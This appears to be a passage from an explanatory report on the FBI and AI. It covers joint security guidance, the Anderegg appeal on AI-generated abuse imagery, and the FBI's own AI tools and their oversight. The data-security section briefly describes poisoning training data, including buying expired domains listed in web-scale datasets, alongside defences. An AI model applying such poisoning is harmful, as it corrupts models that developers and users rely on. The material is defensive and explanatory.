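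Each agency brings different knowledge. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks, opened its AI Security Center in 2023 to lead its work on protecting AI. CISA knows the networks of civilian agencies and of companies that run essential services. The FBI learns from its investigations how attackers got in, and victims can report attacks to its field offices. Foreign partners add their own experience and share the advice with organisations in their countries. The agencies do not publish who wrote which part of the advice, so the FBI's influence is hard to judge.

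None of this advice is binding. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to take particular security measures, but these documents are not such orders.

### Installing a model built by someone else

The NSA's AI Security Center led the work on *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from the other four Five Eyes countries. It is for organisations that take a model built by someone else and run it on their own computers or in a private cloud. It does not cover companies whose staff use a chatbot on the developer's servers.

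Suppose a hospital wants to install a model to summarise patients' notes. Under the guidance, it would first secure the environment in which the model will run. Its security staff would ask the developer for a threat model, which describes the likely attacks and the defences against them. They would then run the system in a restricted part of the network, so that an attacker who took control of it could not easily reach the rest of the hospital's network.

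Next, the staff would check the model itself. Some model files can run hidden code when opened, so the agencies recommend first inspecting and scanning a model in a separate area. They also recommend comparing its digital signature or checksum, a short code calculated from the file, with the one the developer supplied. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it, but not that the developer trained the model safely, so the hospital also has to test how the model behaves.

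The hospital would then protect the model weights, the learned numbers the model runs on, because anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. The agencies recommend keeping the weights in an isolated store or in hardware designed to protect secrets, and limiting how other software can access them. Keeping the original weights secret has little point if the hospital downloaded a publicly available model, but if it trained the model further on patients' notes, the new weights may reveal something about those patients.

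To control access, the agencies recommend giving people only the permissions their jobs require, using login methods that resist phishing, and having administrators work from dedicated computers. Google already used two-factor logins and kept records of file transfers, yet Ding evaded detection for more than a year because he was allowed to open the documents he copied. Tighter permissions can reduce how much one employee can take, but someone still has to monitor what employees do with the files they are allowed to open.

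The hospital would record what goes into the model, what comes out and any errors. Many repetitive questions, for example, could mean someone is trying to copy the model's behaviour or extract its training data. Monitoring has limits at a large company. One system at Google handled about six million upload and download events a day, according to testimony at Ding's trial. The hospital would also install security updates promptly and repeat its accuracy and security tests before switching to a new version of the model.

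### Protecting the data

A well-guarded model can still fail because of the data it was trained on. The NSA's AI Security Center, CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It divides this problem into three risks.

The data supply chain is a risk because developers often train models on data that other people collected. Some large collections are lists of web addresses, and the pages behind them can change after the list's creator has checked them. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could buy expired web domains on such a list and put new content there. They estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01 per cent of either of two popular image collections. The main defence is to record where data came from and publish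 a checksum for each item, so that a developer can reject anything that has changed. Checksums work best for files that rarely change, because even a harmless edit to a web page changes its checksum.

Attackers may also alter training data to make a model give wrong answers, a technique called data poisoning. The agencies recommend restricting who can change the data, digitally signing approved versions, and screening for unusual entries before training. Screening is the weakest of these defences because a careful attacker will try to make poisoned examples look ordinary.

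Data drift occurs when new data stops resembling the data the model learned from because the world has changed. For instance, a hospital might start using equipment that records results in a different form. The agencies advise comparing incoming data and the model's results with earlier ones, and retraining the model when they diverge. Drift usually involves no attacker, but it often builds up slowly, so a sudden change is a reason to look for tampering.

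### Other guidance and its effect

The FBI has co-sealed guidance for other audiences too, including advice to organisations on deepfakes in September 2023. Three of the other documents from 2023 to 2025 deal with building or using AI systems securely:

| Date | Guidance | Lead agencies | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | UK National Cyber Security Centre and CISA | Developers should build in security from design through to operation |
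| January 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Australian Signals Directorate | Organisations should understand threats such as poisoned data and manipulated inputs before they use AI |
| December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | CISA and Australian Signals Directorate | Operators of industrial control systems should keep people in charge and have a safe fallback if the AI fails |

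No agency appears to have published figures on how many organisations follow any of this advice, or on whether those that do suffer fewer attacks. Both would be difficult to measure, because organisations do not have to report what they have adopted and many attacks remain secret. CISA has better information about its binding orders, some of which require federal agencies to report their progress. The number of seals on the joint AI guidance shows only how widely governments agree with it.

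## Suspects' use of AI as evidence and the FBI's own AI tools

The FBI's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Created by Generative AI and Similar Online Tools* (2024), a public service announcement of 29 March, warned that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) made with AI is illegal. It said that federal law bans producing, sharing, selling and possessing any CSAM, "including realistic computer-generated images". It also mentioned teenagers who had used AI to make clothed classmates appear nude in photographs. A federal appeals court has since held that the ban on possession cannot be as broad as the bureau said.

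### The Anderegg case

In October 2023 Meta reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. They found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them CSAM, according to The Independent. In 2024 prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending them to a child under 16.

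The evidence includes messages in which the account's user told the minor that he had made the pictures by typing descriptions into Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg installed it on his own laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and used "negative prompts", instructions about what to leave out, to exclude adults. Prompts can be strong evidence of intent because they record what the user asked for. But a program on a private laptop does not send its prompts to a company that might report them. This case came to light only because someone sent the images through Instagram.

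District Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge in 2025 and let the other three stand. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 a three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. Judge Lee (2026) wrote the opinion.

The dispute was over how three Supreme Court rulings fit together. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, which roughly means patently offensive sexual material without serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the court held that the government may not punish people merely for having obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban possession of sexual images of real children, because the images record a child's abuse and demand for them encourages more abuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free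 Speech Coalition* (2002), the court struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images of children that applied whether or not the images were obscene, reasoning that making them did not involve abusing a child.

Congress responded in 2003 with a law limited to obscene images, which applies even if the child does not exist. Prosecutors used that law against Anderegg, and they conceded that his images neither depict an actual child nor can be linked to one. The appeals court therefore had to decide whether to treat obscene pictures of invented children like other obscenity or like pictures of real abuse. It chose the former, which leaves the law in that circuit as follows:

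| Material | Distributing it | Possessing it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real children | Criminal | Criminal |
| Obscene images with no real child | Criminal | Protected |
| Images with no real child that are not obscene | Protected | Protected |

The government had argued that *Stanley* was different because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. According to Law.co's copy of the full opinion, *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors also argued that these images should be treated like pictures of real abuse. They said that offenders could use the images to groom children, that viewing them could make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real images, and that AI pictures make it harder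 to prove that a child in a photograph is real. The judges held that the Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002 and that only the Supreme Court could reverse that ruling.

The arguments about grooming and normalisation failed partly for lack of evidence. In 2002 the Supreme Court left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. The appeals court said that prosecutors had only restated their old arguments, and that the judges had looked at the research themselves and found it inconclusive. Better studies could therefore matter in a later case.

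Changes in technology have strengthened the argument about proof more than the other arguments. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2002 that the government might have a compelling interest in a narrow ban if it could no longer prove that images showed real children. In a separate opinion joined by one colleague, Judge Lee noted that some experts think this has now happened, and said the courts would benefit from new guidance. He cited reports that AI images strain investigators' resources and that offenders can disguise photographs of real abuse as computer-generated.

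The child-protection group PACT also wants the Supreme Court to revisit the question. Its *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026) objects that image generators learn from existing pictures, so their output "is not created in a vacuum". That argument would be hard to use against Anderegg because prosecutors concede that they cannot link his images to any actual child. In November, Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) was still calling on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

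The appeals court's ruling binds federal trial courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but it leaves most of the FBI's warning intact. Anderegg still faces the charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images. The ruling also offers little defense to people who alter a classmate's photograph, because the picture involves a real child. The Supreme Court did not rule on altered photographs in 2002, but it described them as closer to images of real abuse. The FBI's warning is now too broad about people who keep obscene images of invented children at home, and investigators are unlikely to discover many of these people unless they share the images.

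### Director Patel's case for AI

The FBI also uses AI in its own investigations, including searches for abused children. Its director, Kash Patel, argued for adopting AI quickly in a 2026 opinion article for Fox News. He wrote that AI had "almost zero role" at the bureau when he arrived and compared its computer systems to a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer.

One of Patel's main examples is the National Threat Operations Center, which takes calls from the public about possible crimes and attacks. AI tools transcribe each call, draft a summary and search the bureau's records for related threats. They also score each tip so that the staff who assess them see the most serious ones early. Patel says this process helped the FBI stop someone who was planning a mass shooting at a North Carolina preschool.

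Patel gives no name, date or court record for that case, so outsiders cannot check what the software contributed. The process begins with a tip from a person, and an examiner might have recognised the danger without a score. A serious threat with a low score may also wait longer than it would have in a simple queue. He gives no figures on how quickly staff reached urgent tips before and after the change, or on how often the software underrated one. Such figures would be better evidence than a single success.

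His example of altered fingerprints is smaller but more convincing. Some people burn, cut or bite their fingertips to avoid identification, and the FBI's automatic matching used to miss the altered prints. In 2025, a new AI tool detected 34 identities with altered prints, leading to arrests. This result is easier to credit to AI because the older system had failed at the same task.

Patel says the FBI located 6,300 missing children in 2025, 30 per cent more than the year before, and arrested 2,000 abusers, a rise of 20 per cent, "largely thanks to these improvements". More agents, more reports or different priorities could also have raised both numbers, and he does not identify the cases in which AI made a difference.

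The FBI's need for help with large amounts of data is easier to show. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the FBI had more than 75 terabytes of data to review, including material from over 75 search warrants. Patel says the results of one warrant can contain 180,000 messages and take six or seven analysts four or five weeks to review. If all 75 sets of results were that large, one analyst would need roughly 35 to 50 years to read them.

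AI translation speeds up this work. Patel says the FBI's models are about 80 per cent accurate, so its linguists can concentrate on the remaining 20 per cent, but he doesn't mention that they would first need to know which passages the models got wrong. A fluent mistranslation may look like a correct sentence, so linguists would still have to check any passage that investigators planned to rely on.

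### Facial recognition as a source of leads

Patel also credits facial recognition with helping agents in Richmond, Virginia, save two children, aged 8 and 12, from a man who will spend 50 years in prison. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026) reports that the FBI's published list of AI uses describes tools that suggest facial matches to generate investigative leads. In 2025, the bureau began about five projects that use such matches and other data, and four were already operating when it published the list.

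A lead is a reason to investigate someone further, not proof of who is in the picture. The software can suggest a person who merely looks similar, especially if the image is poor, and it cannot find the right person if they are not in the collection it searches. Investigators can guard against a wrong match by looking for independent evidence, such as where the person was at the time. This safeguard is weaker if they assume the match is correct and look only for facts that support it.

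The FBI issued a policy on buying, tracking and evaluating facial recognition systems in August 2022 and another on their use in December 2023. It also works with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, to test the accuracy of some systems. These details come from *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. Accuracy tests do not measure how carefully agents handle a match afterwards.

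### How many AI tools the FBI has

Federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI use cases. The FBI had 19 in the inventory for 2024 and 50 in the one for 2025, which the Justice Department published in January 2026. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that Katie Noyes, the bureau's chief AI officer, told a conference in August that the FBI had 139 approved use cases. By October, Patel was saying the total had passed 140, according to Casiano's *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026).

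Much of the growth in the inventory came from uses outside law enforcement, which rose from 4 to 23, while law enforcement uses rose from 15 to 27. Patel's article gives examples of such non-law-enforcement work, including an AI assistant for business operations that he says helped cut $300 million in spending.

These totals do not all measure the same thing. An approved tool may not yet be in use, and an FBI spokesperson said further approvals would appear in the next annual inventory. The bureau's internal count may also be broader, since it began including national security systems in its own inventory in 2024. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* withheld some information about the 2024 entries as law-enforcement sensitive.

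Some of the reported growth may also come from better counting. The Department of Justice as a whole listed 241 AI uses in 2024, 1,507 per cent more than in 2023, which implies an earlier total of only about 15. The department probably did not acquire more than 200 AI tools in twelve months. It said it had taken "a rigorous approach to data collection" for the 2024 list and was still gathering reports. The FBI was preparing its first inventory of all its AI uses that year and was still cataloguing them in November, so its starting figure of 19 may have been too low.

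Patel claimed in September 2026 that the bureau's use of AI had grown by 605 per cent since he became director. Ferreira (2026), in *Kash Patel says that AI use at the FBI has increased*, called the figure "seemingly unsupported" but possibly "grounded in truth". Patel may have been counting use cases, since a rise from 19 to 134 would be an increase of 605 per cent. If so, the FBI had about 19 when he took over, which is hard to describe as almost none.

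The Inspector General's audit of December 2024, shortly before Patel's arrival, supports part of his account. It found that the FBI was in the "early stages" of adopting AI and had old computer systems, no research budget for testing new tools and trouble competing with private companies' pay. A survey of the bureau's AI needs, begun in November 2023, was still unfinished. But the FBI already had a chief AI officer and a council that reviewed AI projects, so Patel inherited some AI oversight.

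### Who checks the tools

The council dates from November 2021. A team that wanted to use AI had to submit a form describing the tool's purpose, benefits, privacy risks and monitoring plans. Council members questioned the team and voted on whether the project met ethical requirements. If it failed, the team had to revise its plan or abandon the tool. Patel says he set up an AI Review Board to "streamline" the bureau's efforts, and Noyes says every use case now goes through the board for testing in several environments.

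The auditors mainly examined whether the FBI was adopting AI quickly enough, and did not investigate civil liberties. Congress had ordered the review in a 2022 defence law meant to speed up the intelligence agencies' use of AI. The FBI had met three of the five requirements it could meet without waiting for another agency. It had not sent Congress a report, due in June 2023, on its AI work, or given its purchasing officials a more flexible contracting power. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General made five recommendations to the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, including that the FBI finish its survey of needs.

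The audit also found that any internal approval system could miss some AI. FBI staff said that suppliers can build AI into a product without disclosing it, so employees might use AI that nobody at the bureau has reviewed. Suppliers also don't have to have their models independently tested. This is a particular concern for the FBI's most sensitive tools, because outside companies built all but one of them.

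Those tools are "high-impact" uses of AI, meaning they can seriously affect people's rights or safety and so require extra safeguards. The FBI disclosed nine such uses in January 2026, all in law enforcement and already in operation, but had not completed the required risk management steps for any of them. The Justice Department missed a 3 April deadline set by the White House's Office of Management and Budget and had still not published an updated inventory in August, FedScoop reported.

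The tools may be accurate and already tested despite the missed deadline, and the review board may have examined all nine. But the public cannot see the board's findings, and the federal requirements exist partly so that people outside an agency do not have to rely on its assurances.

Civil liberties researchers raised this problem as soon as the inventory came out. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that the descriptions made it extremely hard to tell how good the tools were or who was checking them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the department had failed for a second year to report how it managed risks. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, found the descriptions vague, with labels such as "search tool" and "chatbot".

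The critics also doubted that the inventory was complete. It gave 2025 as the starting date for all three clearly labelled facial recognition tools, although the FBI had reportedly used the technology for years. The bureau's own policies from 2022 and 2023 support that doubt. The entries may describe new versions of older systems, but a reader could easily conclude that the FBI had only just started using facial recognition.

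The FBI has wide power to open investigations and access to many databases. Eddington's broader concern is that AI tools, used together, would let it assemble a fairly complete profile of almost anyone in the country. More accurate software would not answer this objection, because even a correct profile of an innocent person is an intrusion. Limiting whom agents may search for and recording their searches would address it more directly.

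The FBI did not provide further information for the January article, but Noyes defended its approach in August. She said the bureau now judges risk application by application, trusting some tools more and sending others "back to the drawing board". That suggests the board does not approve every tool it receives. Figures on how many tools it has rejected, and why, would help outsiders judge how strict it is.

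Noyes also said the FBI builds its tools so that it can replace one AI model with another: "We can plug and play." This keeps the bureau from depending on one supplier, which is useful when, as she admitted, prices are "a little steep". It also means that a tool can change after its approval. The security guidance that the FBI co-sealed in 2024 tells organisations to repeat their tests before switching to a new version of a model, which applies to the bureau's own tools too.
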